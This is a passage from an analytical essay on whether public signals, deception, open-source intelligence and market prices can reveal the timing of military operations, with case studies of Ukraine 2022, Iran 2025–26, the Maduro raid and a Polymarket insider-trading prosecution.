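A signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 can be common or rare. Suppose each of the two signals in the worked example appears before half of all strikes and in 5 percent of the 48-hour periods with no strike. Among 3,000 periods like the one in the example, 80 will contain a strike. The observer can raise the alarm when either signal appears, when one particular signal appears, or only when both do.

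| Alarm raised when | Strikes warned of | Strikes missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal appears | 60 | 20 | 285 | 17% |
| The first signal appears | 40 | 40 | 146 | 22% |
| Both signals appear | 20 | 60 | 7 | 73% |

An observer who waits for both signals gets almost no false alarms but misses three strikes in four. These figures are calculated as if the signals were independent. If the second always accompanies the first, waiting for both gives the same results as waiting for the first alone. An observer who still treated them as independent would estimate a 73 percent chance of a strike each time they appeared, but a strike would follow only 22 percent of the time.

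The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of an attack is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A shipping company that can divert a vessel for a tenth of that loss should do so when the probability is 22 percent, even though the diversion will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. A government thinking of striking first needs far stronger evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a fuller model that also includes the time a response takes and the option of waiting for another signal. Waiting may produce better evidence but leave too little time to respond.

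A forecaster can easily look accurate by never raising the alarm. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and reportedly said he had been wrong only twice.

False alarms also make people stop listening to warnings. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on western Europe, often at the last minute. Grabo notes that some of the warnings had been correct when analysts issued them, but when the attack came on 10 May 1940, the French and Dutch had not alerted their forces. In May 1973, the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely than it did that October, when one came. According to a note in Betts's article, the chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility over the May alarm and could not persuade his colleagues in October.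 By August 2026, ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) had listed seven threatened attacks that President Trump had not carried out.

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if it prompts the target to prepare and the attacker then calls off the operation because it has lost surprise. An observer who scores forecasts only by whether the attack came will count that warning as an error.

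### Secret dates and undecided dates

A government may be hiding the date of an attack, or it may not have chosen one yet. Public evidence can in principle reveal a hidden date because people have to act on that date, for example by reporting for duty or launching tankers. If nobody has chosen a date, even someone who could read every file in the defence ministry would have to estimate what the leader will do.

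How well any forecaster can perform depends on whether the date is set but hidden or still undecided. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. Suppose the best possible estimate, given everything anyone could know, is a 60 percent chance that the leader will order a strike tomorrow. A forecaster who says 60 percent will score 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, on average, while someone who knows nothing and always says 50 percent will score 0.25. If the date is set but hidden, more evidence can move the best estimate towards 0 or 100 percent and the score towards 0. That improvement has to wait for the decision if the leader hasn't made one.

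The United States had been building up its forces for weeks before the American and Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Reuters' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* reports that many in the administration thought it was only a matter of when Trump would decide to go ahead. Bad weather had ruled out one possible date a few days earlier. On 26 February, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump had not decided whether to strike, according to Fortune (2026). A timeline in The Republic says that Trump gave the order on the afternoon of 27 February and the operation began at 1:15 a.m. Washington time the next day. The Jerusalem Post reported that the choice between Friday night and Saturday morning also seems to have depended on late intelligence about where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be meeting other officials.

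So planners had dates in mind well before the president committed to one. An outsider might have discovered a planned date, but the plan could still change until the president gave the order. The same limit applied to the chatbots that named dates in February 2026. Outsiders could not tell from Vance's statement whether a date had been set, because an official protecting a secret date would say the same thing as one describing real indecision.

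Later episodes were even less predictable. In May, Trump announced that he was suspending an attack planned for the following day, and later said he had been an hour away from ordering it. Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026) cites US officials who said he had not decided to strike. In June he cancelled strikes hours beforehand, which surprised the military, according to officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US army was reportedly only hours from striking Iran*. Public data could not have given a forecaster a better view of that decision than the people preparing the strikes had.

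An undecided date is still partly predictable. Weather, the arrival of a last unit, a negotiating deadline or a leader's habits can make some days much more likely than others, and a good forecaster will replace the even spread in the worked example with an uneven one. The limit applies to the uncertainty that remains after the forecaster has taken these factors into account.

### How deception changes the arithmetic

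A government can try to hide an operation by bringing the likelihood ratio of its visible preparations closer to 1. One way is to make the same preparations when no attack is coming. In the worked example, the first signal preceded half of all strikes and appeared in 5 percent of other periods. If the government holds enough exercises that the signal appears in 25 percent of those other periods, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2. The signal then raises the chance of a strike in the next 48 hours from 2.7 percent to only 5.2 percent, instead of 22 percent. Hiding the preparations before most real attacks, so that the signal precedes only one strike in ten, also lowers the ratio from 10 to 2.

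A government planning an attack can also create misleading signals, as the United States did with a decoy bomber flight in June 2025. Grabo lists an offer to negotiate just before an attack among the simple ruses that can work. An Israeli intelligence official told Axios that before the February 2026 strikes, the United States and Israel wanted to signal that no attack was imminent so that Khamenei would feel safe (*U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say*, 2026). One Israeli official said the talks scheduled in Geneva that week were meant to fill the time until the new strike date, although accounts differ on their purpose. Once observers know that a government may use talks this way, a scheduled meeting is much weaker evidence that no attack will come before it.

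Deception makes the dependence between signals a bigger problem. A single deception plan can produce a reassuring statement, a diplomatic trip and a leak to a friendly reporter, and an observer who treats these as three independent signs that no operation is imminent will be far too confident. According to Grabo, planting a false date is one of the easiest deception tactics.

Concealing an operation can itself leave evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when American intelligence was no longer picking up radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers. They concluded that the silence was considerable evidence, which analysts at the time misread. Schweitzer's team had trouble with this kind of evidence because analysts received reports of events but hardly ever of things that had not happened. The team sometimes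 added an item for the likelihood that nothing else would have occurred if an attack were coming. News articles also rarely report what has not happened, so a language model that relies on them may never take it into account.

### Can better analysis prevent surprise?

The study of warning also takes its best-known terms from Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter separated signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around it. The United States had decoded Japanese cables and had reports of ship movements, but "there was as much noise as there were significant sounds", she wrote (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*). The signals were spread across several agencies, and according to her publisher, Stanford University Press, some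 got lost among signs of a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. The signals that mattered became obvious only after the attack.

In the foreword to her book, the economist Thomas Schelling put more weight on what officials had been prepared to consider. He warned of "a poverty of expectations", an obsession with a few familiar dangers. In Bayes' rule, this is a problem with the prior odds. If analysts start by giving an attack on Hawaii one chance in ten thousand, two independent signals with likelihood ratios of 10 raise it to only about 1 percent. If they start at zero, no evidence can raise it, and Schweitzer told analysts to use a very small number instead.

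Richard Betts, a political scientist, went further and argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence of an attack is usually ambiguous and reforms designed to prevent the last failure decay or cause new problems. For example, analysts who always assume the worst raise more false alarms. Betts blamed major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less on analysts missing data. Almost 30 years later, in a book that FAS reviewed, he still held that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures".

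One objection is that some failures may be inevitable while many others are not. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds two propositions in Betts's work: accurate signals are always available before a major failure, and failures will happen anyway. The first gives people a reason to keep improving their methods even if the second is true. Betts favoured gradual reform. Grabo thought the Americans could have avoided the Pearl Harbor disaster by fully using their available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that their method could have given decision-makers valuable information in 1941, because even a low probability of such a damaging attack justified attention.

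However, there is limited evidence that formal methods would have done better. Blum and Paté-Cornell already knew the outcome when they chose their case and judged its signals. Schweitzer's project avoided hindsight by forecasting events as they unfolded, and its calculations moved towards "no war" sooner than the analysts' intuitive judgments did. But none of the hostilities it covered occurred during the study, so it couldn't test whether the method would warn of one.

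Language models are most likely to help with a problem Grabo described in detail, which is that analysts in a crisis received more than they could read. Foreign newspapers went untranslated, and nobody had time to search the files for what had arrived weeks earlier, so historians later used far more of the evidence than the analysts had. A model can read much of that material in time. It could also count how often a supposed warning sign had appeared without an attack following, which would replace some of the guesswork in likelihood ratios with recorded frequencies. In 1972 Zlotnick described pragmatists in the intelligence services who wished for that kind of evidence and felt that more of it would do more to produce sound conclusions than any formal logic.

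## What did open sources show before past operations?

The public could see forces gathering before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. There is good evidence in only one case that outsiders recognised from public data that the operation was starting, and they did so about an hour before the official announcement. For each operation, this section covers what was public beforehand, who read it correctly and when, what people missed, and how many similar alarms were not followed by an operation. The last is the hardest to establish because few people write about build-ups that didn't lead to an operation.

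### Ukraine, February 2022

Russia spent months moving troops towards Ukraine in plain view. Satellite companies sold images of the camps, and people along the routes posted videos of armoured vehicles. Graduate students at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California followed the build-up with their professor, Jeffrey Lewis. White (2022), one of the students, recalls in *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* that an invasion seemed inevitable and only the date was uncertain.

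On 22 February another student, Steven De La Fuente, noticed a Russian unit near Belgorod in a radar image from Capella Space. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness. The vehicles stood in formation just off a highway, and the soldiers were not setting up camp. After a tip, White found a TikTok video of the same unit on the road.

The next afternoon a third student, John Ford, opened Google Maps to see whether military activity was disrupting ordinary traffic. A little after 5 p.m. in California, or about 3 a.m. local time, the map showed a traffic jam exactly where the unit had been. The students were nervous about announcing a war on that basis, but Lewis wasn't, and he posted "Someone's on the move". The team then watched the jam creep towards the border.

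Google works out traffic from the location and speed of phones. In Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, Lewis said he thought these phones belonged to ordinary people whom the Russian column was keeping off the road. He called the common assumption that soldiers had left their own phones on almost certainly wrong. If he was right, the column could have been detected even if every soldier's phone was off.

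The traffic jam would have meant little on its own, since an accident or roadworks can also block a road at night. Lewis said the team could interpret it only because they already knew an armoured unit was there. The radar image, the video and the traffic data came from different instruments, so a fault in one would not have produced the others. But a unit leaving for an exercise could have produced all three, so they were much less independent as evidence of war.

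Published accounts disagree about how early the warning came. White says Putin announced a "special military operation" about an hour after the traffic jam appeared. *A California professor says he spotted Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Musumeci, 2022) puts the gap at hours, while Vice reports that the announcement came first. White was in the room, so hers is the most direct account. An hour is enough time to reach a shelter but not to mobilise an army. The team also couldn't tell from the radar image which day the attack would come, and on the afternoon of the 23rd White was back at work measuring an Iranian missile.

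Observers could not tell from the visible troops what Putin would do with them. The American and British governments, which also had secret intelligence, publicly warned of an invasion. France's intelligence services could see the same build-up but doubted that Russia would invade. They thought conquering Ukraine would be too damaging for Russia, as the head of the French armed forces later acknowledged.

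Public signals also led to false alarms before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed a large force near Ukraine and then announced its withdrawal. In February 2022, news reports citing American officials named the 16th as a likely invasion date, but no attack came that day. Someone who treated every large build-up as the start of an invasion would have correctly predicted the 2022 invasion, but would also have predicted one in 2021 that didn't happen.

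### Iran, June 2025

When Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, it was unclear whether the United States would join in. According to The Japan Times, only the American B-2 bomber can drop the 30,000-pound bombs that had a chance of reaching Iran's underground plant at Fordo. A B-2 movement was therefore a strong indicator of an American strike, which also gave the United States a reason to fake one.

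On the night of 20 June, hobbyists saw tankers leave Oklahoma, fly towards the B-2s' base in Missouri and then turn west (Air Data News, *The sky lied*, 2025). The lead tanker became the most tracked flight in the world, according to Flightradar24's *How the world tracked the B-2 diversion flights*. A second group of tankers took off from California. *Pentagon Elaborate ruse made Tehran look wrong way* (Borger, 2025) describes amateurs plotting the bombers' progress as they met tankers and checked in with air traffic controllers. Reuters' *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out* (2025) reports that experts thought the bombers might be pre-positioning on Guam in case President Trump decided to strike. Others saw the flight as pressure on Iran to negotiate. The White House had said on 19 June that Trump would decide within two weeks, which fitted either interpretation.

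The flight was a decoy. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that only an extremely small number of planners and leaders had known about the deception. The Aviationist (2025) quotes his account that seven other B-2s flew east for 18 hours with minimal communication, refuelling several times. They reached their targets at about 6:40 p.m. Washington time on 21 June, according to PBS's *How U.S. stealth bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites without detection* (2025). Flightradar24 found no transponder signal from the eastbound force until almost five hours later, when at least six tankers appeared near Crete on the way home.

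The tracks that people followed came from real tankers and B-2s flying west. TWZ's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii* (2025) reported that one of the decoy bombers had to divert to Hawaii. People mistakenly took the absence of eastbound tracks to mean that nothing was flying east. The number of decoys also remained unclear, as Borger gives eight bombers, while TWZ thought there might have been only two.

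News reports made the error harder to catch. TWZ notes that several outlets cited anonymous officials who said the bombers were going to Guam. These reports seemed to independently confirm the tracking data, but both matched the story that the planners wanted people to believe. The officials may have believed it too, since so few people knew the truth. A language model searching the news that day would have found officials' statements that agreed with the tracking data.

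The decoy left strategic warning intact, because bombers on their way to Guam were still a good reason to raise estimates of the chance of a strike over the following weeks. But it damaged tactical warning, because an observer who thought the crews still had to land and wait for an order might wrongly have lowered their estimate for that night.

Earlier alarms about Iran had not led to immediate strikes. According to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, Israeli officials warned in 2022 that Iran could have weapons-grade uranium within two weeks, and several studies predicted pre-emptive air strikes. The American strikes came three years later. In the spring of 2025 the United States sent at least six B-2 bombers to Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. Many commentators read this as a threat to Iran, but the bombers returned home in May without attacking it.

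Some officers still think that hobbyists reveal too much. In February 2026, Major Claire Randolph, chief of weapons and tactics at US Air Forces Central Command, complained about "Twitter feeds of randos" that consolidate aircraft movements. Straight Arrow News' *'Twitter randos' are tracking US military flights* quotes her saying that some of this would be secret or even top secret if American analysts did it. This is classification by compilation, in which unclassified facts become classified when combined, but here the government does not own the compilation. Her complaint is compatible with the decoy's success, because a false trail fools only people who have learned to trust flight tracking.

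### Venezuela, January 2026

The American military build-up around Venezuela lasted for months. By December 2025, an aircraft carrier was in the Caribbean, US forces had been attacking alleged drug boats since September, and Trump was openly threatening strikes on land. It was therefore public knowledge that the United States might attack.

Outsiders knew much less about the plan, and the intelligence work behind it was not public. CIA teams on the ground had spent five months preparing, according to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of an analysis by Josh Luberisse. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* (2026) adds that overhead and ground intelligence had established Maduro's "pattern of life", meaning his habits and movements.

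The Caracas raid involved more than 150 aircraft and took place under a full moon, yet it achieved complete surprise. Special forces usually prefer dark nights, so an observer who used the moon to narrow down the date might have ruled out that night. The assault force reached its target at 2:01 a.m. Caracas time (1:01 a.m. in Washington), according to The Aviationist (2026).

The date remained undecided until the last evening. Caine said that the force had stood ready through Christmas and New Year, and that Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Washington time, a little over two hours before the helicopters arrived. Public data could show that the forces were ready, but that would not have revealed the date, because they had been ready for weeks.

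There is no well-documented case of anyone using public signals to work out the night of the raid on Maduro. One trader made a well-timed bet on his removal, and some news organisations knew of the raid and held back their reports, but neither fact shows that they inferred the timing from public signals. But "total surprise" is the attackers' own description, and somebody may have guessed correctly without leaving a record.

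Several earlier dates had looked at least as likely as the actual date of the raid. At the end of October, press reports said that strikes on Venezuelan military sites could begin at any moment. On 29 November Trump declared the airspace over the country closed, which might well have been the prelude to an air attack, but the raid came five weeks later.

White House photographs show that American officials were also monitoring the hobbyists' OSINT accounts during the raid to protect the operation's secrecy. According to The Aviationist, something similar happened during the June 2025 strikes. Commanders who do this can learn which movements have attracted attention and change the plan, so a correct inference may become wrong once it is published.

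### The Pentagon pizza index

A much more popular warning sign is how busy the pizza shops near the Pentagon are. According to the theory, staff who work late on an operation order food, so business picks up before an attack. Washingtonian's *Did Busy Pizza Shops Really Predict US Airstrikes on Iran?* traces the theory to Frank Meeks, who owned nearly 60 Domino's franchises around Washington and noticed a spike in orders to the CIA and the Pentagon the day before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

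Since August 2024, an account on X called Pentagon Pizza Report has posted similar observations based on Google's estimates of how busy each pizza shop is. Google counts phones whose owners have agreed to share their location and compares the number with a normal day's. The estimates do not show how many pizzas people order or where they take them.

Three apparent successes made the account famous. At 6:59 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2025, it reported a "HUGE surge" at nearly all the pizza shops near the Pentagon, according to Al-Monitor's *Pizza delivery monitor alerts to secret Israel attack* (2025). Israel attacked Iran about an hour later. But the United States had publicly ordered staff to leave its embassy in Baghdad the day before, which was a clearer warning. Daily Dot (2025) gives other possible explanations for the surge, such as planning for a military parade that weekend.

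The other two posts came too late to predict the attacks. On 21 June the account reported high activity at a Papa John's less than an hour before Trump announced the strikes on Iran at about 7:50 p.m., but the bombers had reached their targets at about 6:40. OutKick's *Major Pizza Order Surge Near Pentagon May Have Tipped Off Media* nevertheless suggests that the account had predicted the attack. On 3 January 2026 the account reported a rush at about 2 a.m., an hour after the assault force in the Venezuela operation had arrived. Daily News' *The Pentagon Pizza Theory explained* (2026) places the rush "right before" the operation.

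The signal's misses attract less attention. The account also treats an unusually quiet bar near the Pentagon as a sign that staff are working overtime. But The New Arab's *What is the Pentagon Pizza Meter* reports that the same bar was packed on the night the National Security Council met to discuss joining Israel's war. American bombs fell four days later. Meeks also noticed heavy orders from the White House in January 1998, just after the Monica Lewinsky scandal broke, so late-night pizza may accompany crises unrelated to war.

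The more places an account watches, the more often one of them will look unusual on the night of an attack by chance. Suppose an account follows five pizza shops and a bar, and each looks unusual on one night in twenty, independently of the others. At least one will look unusual on about 26 percent of nights, so about the same share of attacks would have a matching signal even if activity at these places had no connection with them.

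One amateur analyst tried to test the theory and found no support for it. The analyst chose three operations before looking at the data, then collected 648 of the account's posts. A long gap in the posts made it impossible to test the first operation, the 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. For the June 2025 strikes and the Maduro raid, the analyst compared activity at the pizza shops with activity at the bar, to allow for nights when everything was busy. Neither operation coincided with a spike, and the Maduro raid fell at a low point. This evidence is weak because it covers only two operations and the account probably posts more often when something looks unusual. A proper test would need Google's figures for every night.

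Ryan Fedasiuk, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told Washingtonian that the data were not reliable but could serve as one indicator among many. He had seen no evidence that foreign intelligence services used them, but would be surprised if none were trying. The signal is also easy to fake, and ordering pizza to do so would cost far less than flying bombers across the Pacific. Daily Dot (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, joked in February 2026 about ordering lots of pizza on random nights "to throw everybody off".

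### How analysts check open sources

Analysts need to know what normal looks like before they can recognise a warning. White says her team looks for deviations from normal patterns, and Lewis credited the team's success partly to its "incredibly data rich" picture of ordinary life. The pizza posts lack a comparable record of normal activity.

To verify a photograph or video, analysts look for the earliest copy online. They compare buildings and terrain with maps and satellite images, and check whether the shadows and weather fit the claimed time. This work has become harder. After the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) found old footage presented as new and many images made with artificial intelligence.

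A quick correction may not stop a false image from spreading. In May 2023 a Twitter user posted a picture of black smoke and reported a large explosion near the Pentagon. Eleven minutes later the user wrote that there seemed to be no evidence of an attack. A day later, a Facebook video showed the original post, according to PolitiFact's *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*.

Investigators working after an event have more time to check evidence carefully than analysts trying to tell whether an attack will come tonight. *How flight tracking data explains failed maritime rescue efforts* (2026) describes how Airwars researchers and The Intercept used flight data to examine the search for survivors of American strikes on boats. They found critical delays, contradicting official claims of an "immediate" response. They also knew roughly where and when to look. Before an operation,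 an analyst often doesn't, and has to judge whether a missing track means that no aircraft was there or that one had its transponder switched off.

Repeated posts about the lead tanker in June 2025 didn't add independent evidence, because everyone who followed it was looking at the same signal. Analysts learn more by adding a different kind of source, as the Middlebury team did when it compared a radar image with road traffic.

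White remembers the students worrying about what would happen if they made a mistake, but checking cannot correct for the way people choose which stories to tell afterwards. If roadworks had caused the jam near Belgorod, few people would have heard about it. In an article published seven weeks after the invasion, White does not say how many other odd-looking images or traffic jams had been false alarms.

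### Forces, intent and timing

| Operation | Forces | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2022 | Visible for months | Disputed until the attack | Outsiders saw one unit move about an hour before Putin's announcement |
| Iran, June 2025 | Decoy visible, strike force hidden | Attack widely thought possible | Decoy pointed away from that night |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Build-up visible for months | Threat clear, plan to seize Maduro hidden | No documented inference |

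Open sources also showed forces moving before the February 2026 attack on Iran. ClearanceJobs' *The First Casualty Isn't Just Truth, It's Trust* (2026) describes the aircraft movements as "hard to miss". Ukraine may differ from the other two cases on timing because Russia invaded by land. A ground invasion puts large numbers of vehicles on public roads before they cross the border, and they obstruct other traffic. The American operations relied on aircraft that could approach without broadcasting their positions.

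Three famous cases cannot show how often public signals reveal an operation's timing. Even if they were a random sample, one success in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent (95 percent confidence interval). They are not a random sample, because all three ended in an attack, people remember them for their drama, and the same country carried out two of them within seven months. They do show that outsiders can sometimes detect an attack as it begins, and that a government can mislead them with real aircraft. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a list of all comparable build-ups, including those that ended peacefully, and forecasts recorded before the outcome was known.

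## Do market prices and bets give operations away?

People who know about a secret operation can bet on it, and their bets can move a price that anyone can see. Economists have found signs of this in share prices around CIA coups, and prosecutors say an American soldier bet on the January 2026 raid on Caracas before it happened. But an outsider sees only a purchase or a price rise, which can have many other causes. Even someone who read these trades correctly would have learned only that something was likely in the coming weeks or months, not which day it would happen.

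### How a secret reaches a price

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, a "Yes" share pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 7 cents means traders collectively put the chance at roughly 7 percent. Someone who knows the event is much more likely than that can expect to profit by buying, and buying pushes the price up.

How far the price rises after a purchase depends on how many traders might know something. In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom described a dealer who doesn't know which customers are informed, so he treats each order as evidence and updates his prices by Bayes' rule. Suppose the price is 7.4 cents, one trader in fifty knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. The next order will be a purchase 51 percent of the time if the event is coming and 49 percent if it isn't. The likelihood ratio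 is only 1.04, so a purchase raises the price to 7.7 cents. If one trader in five knew the outcome, the ratio would be 1.5 and the price would rise to 10.7 cents.

Insiders want the price to stay low until they have finished buying. Albert Kyle, another economist, showed in the same year that an informed trader without rivals does best by buying gradually, so that other traders' orders hide the purchases. In the example with one informed trader in fifty, thirteen purchases in a row would raise the price only to about 12 cents if the dealer thought each came from a different person.

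Outsiders can often see the purchases. Polymarket's trades go onto a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which account bought what and when, but not who owns the account or why they bought. The buyer may know a secret, or may have drawn a bolder conclusion from the same news everyone else read. Some buyers are gambling or copying another account. A company that would lose money if a government fell might bet on its fall as insurance. A government could also place bets to mislead anyone watching.

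### The soldier and the Maduro contracts

On 23 April 2026 federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he helped plan and carry out the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and had access to classified information about it from around 8 December 2025. He had signed agreements never to reveal such information. Prosecutors say he opened a Polymarket account on about 26 December and started betting the next day. He allegedly made about 13 bets, each that one of four things would happen by 31 January: US forces would be in Venezuela, Maduro would be out of power, the United States would invade, or President Trump would invoke war powers.

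The Justice Department's statement gives the total stake as $33,034 and the date of the last bet as 26 January, which must be an error because the raid took place on 3 January. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), citing the indictment, gives a total of $33,934 and a last bet on 2 January. Most of the money went on Maduro's removal by 31 January. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* (2026) describes more than 436,000 "Yes" shares bought at an average of about 7.4 cents, or about $32,000 in total. Each share was worth a dollar once Polymarket settled the contract. Prosecutors put the total profit at $409,881, about twelve times the stake.

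They also allege that Van Dyke tried to hide what he had done. He reached Polymarket's offshore platform through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026). The Justice Department says he withdrew most of the proceeds on the day of the raid and sent most of his winnings through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. Reports of unusual trading soon appeared in the press and on social media. Around 6 January, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email.

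Three of the five charges fall under the Commodity Exchange Act: using confidential government information for personal gain, stealing nonpublic government information, and commodities fraud. The others are wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and an unlawful monetary transaction. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, filed a civil suit the same day. According to Morrison Foerster, this appears to be the first criminal prosecution for insider trading on a prediction market.

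Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the case but left open for trial whether the contracts were "swaps", a type of derivative that the commodities law covers, or just bets. The answer could decide three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). The defence also disputes that New York is the right place for the trial, as ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reported the week before.

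Van Dyke's lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades, but they have suggested that he could have relied on public information. "Our defense is that all of this information was out there," one of them, Mark Geragos, said at a hearing on 1 December. Prosecutors accuse Van Dyke of misappropriation, meaning that he traded on information he had a duty not to use for himself. Under that theory, guilt depends on where a trader's information came from. A civilian who had followed the build-up in the Caribbean and bought the same shares at the same price would have broken no such duty. The purchase would also have been reasonable, because 7.4 cents was cheap for anyone who gave Maduro even a 20 percent chance of falling in January.

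### What a watcher could have concluded

Anyone who looked only at the price would have been reassured. The alleged purchases averaged 7.4 cents, which would have been impossible if they had quickly driven the price up to 50 cents. The price can therefore have reflected little of what the buyer knew while he was buying.

A more attentive watcher might have noticed a new account making large purchases, all in the same direction. Suppose the watcher started from the market's 7.4 percent chance that Maduro would fall in January, and judged this pattern ten times as likely if he would fall as if he would not. The estimate would rise to 44 percent. But if the watcher considered each of the thirty days from 2 to 31 January equally likely, the chance of his falling within 48 hours would be only 3 percent. A ratio of ten is also generous, because people make such bets for many other reasons. And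 the contract did not specify a raid, so the buyer might just as well have expected a resignation or a coup by Maduro's own officers.

Markets sometimes offer contracts on the same event with several deadlines, and the differences between their prices show how likely traders think the event is in each interval. If a contract with a mid-month deadline costs 5 cents and one with an end-of-month deadline costs 9 cents, traders see a 4 percent chance that the event will happen in the second half of the month. A burst of buying in the earlier contract alone could hint at a date. The bets in the indictment don't provide this kind of hint, because they all had the same deadline.

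If the allegations are true, the buyer couldn't have been sure of the date when he began, because the first bet came six days before Trump gave the order. A contract that runs to the end of the month suits someone who knows that a plan exists but not when the president will approve it.

### Share prices and secret coups

The most careful evidence that government secrets reach prices comes from the Cold War. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied companies that stood to regain property if the CIA overthrew the government that had seized it. They included every CIA attempt at regime change for which planning documents had become public and the target government had taken property from a publicly traded company. The five cases were Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile.

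The economists took 22 dates between 1952 and 1973 from the documents, most of them days when officials had secretly approved, funded or called off an operation. One was the day the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba was killed, and his death stayed secret for almost a month. For each date they calculated the abnormal return on the companies' shares, which is the part of a price change not explained by the wider market. They then scaled each company's return by how much of its value the company had lost.

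The share price of a company that had lost everything rose by an estimated 9.4 percent over the four days beginning with an authorisation (standard error 2.7 points), and by 13.4 percent over 16 days. Prices showed no trend before the authorisations. The rise was no smaller when the economists left out periods when the New York Times was covering the country and its leader. When officials secretly called an operation off, such a company's share price fell by 11.7 percent in four days. That fall is hard to explain if traders were only following public tension, which could have continued after the cancellation.

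The effect was clear in Iran, Guatemala and the Congo, small and uncertain in Chile, and absent in Cuba. In Cuba, so many people may already have expected an attack that another secret approval was no news to traders. President Kennedy complained at the time that Castro needed no spies in the United States because he could read the newspaper. Traders may also have doubted the operation would succeed. Dube and colleagues could not rule out either explanation.

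The study could not identify the traders or the source of the leaks, although officials and companies were often in contact. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during most of these operations, had been a director of United Fruit, the company whose land Guatemala had seized. Five operations are a small sample, and the ones the CIA released documents about may be unusual.

Someone watching the market at the time would have struggled to detect the signal, mainly because it was small. The companies in the sample had lost only part of their property, so their shares rose by an average of about 1.6 percent over four days. The largest rise was about 7.6 percent, for Union Minière, a Belgian mining company in the Congo. Its shares typically moved by 2.7 percent a day, or about 5.4 percent over four days. If the returns followed a normal distribution, a rise that large would occur by chance in about one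 four-day period in thirteen, or roughly five times a year. The economists could detect the effect only because they knew the dates from the archives and could average over many of them.

Even an investor who recognised the signal would not have learned from it when the coup would come. The CIA's director approved the plan to overthrow Guatemala's president on 9 December 1953, and the coup took place about six months later, in June 1954. In Iran, the last approval came on 11 July 1953 and the coup about a month later, in August.

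### The short sales before 7 October

In December 2023 two law professors, Robert Jackson Jr of New York University and Joshua Mitts of Columbia, suggested that traders had known beforehand about Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October and profited from it. They examined short selling, in which investors borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Their most striking evidence came from a fund listed in New York that tracks Israeli shares. Short sales made up 17 percent of the fund's daily trading in September, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?*, and nearly 100 percent on 2 October, according to Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023).

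Jackson and Mitts also calculated that short sellers had made 3.2 billion shekels, or $863 million, on new short sales of a single Israeli bank, Bank Leumi. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange pointed out that it lists share prices in agorot, or hundredths of a shekel, so the potential profit was only 32 million shekels, according to Ynet's *Tel Aviv bourse says no unusual trading ahead of Oct 7*. The professors corrected the currency and reissued the paper three days after it first appeared, but maintained that the trading patterns were troubling, according to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*.

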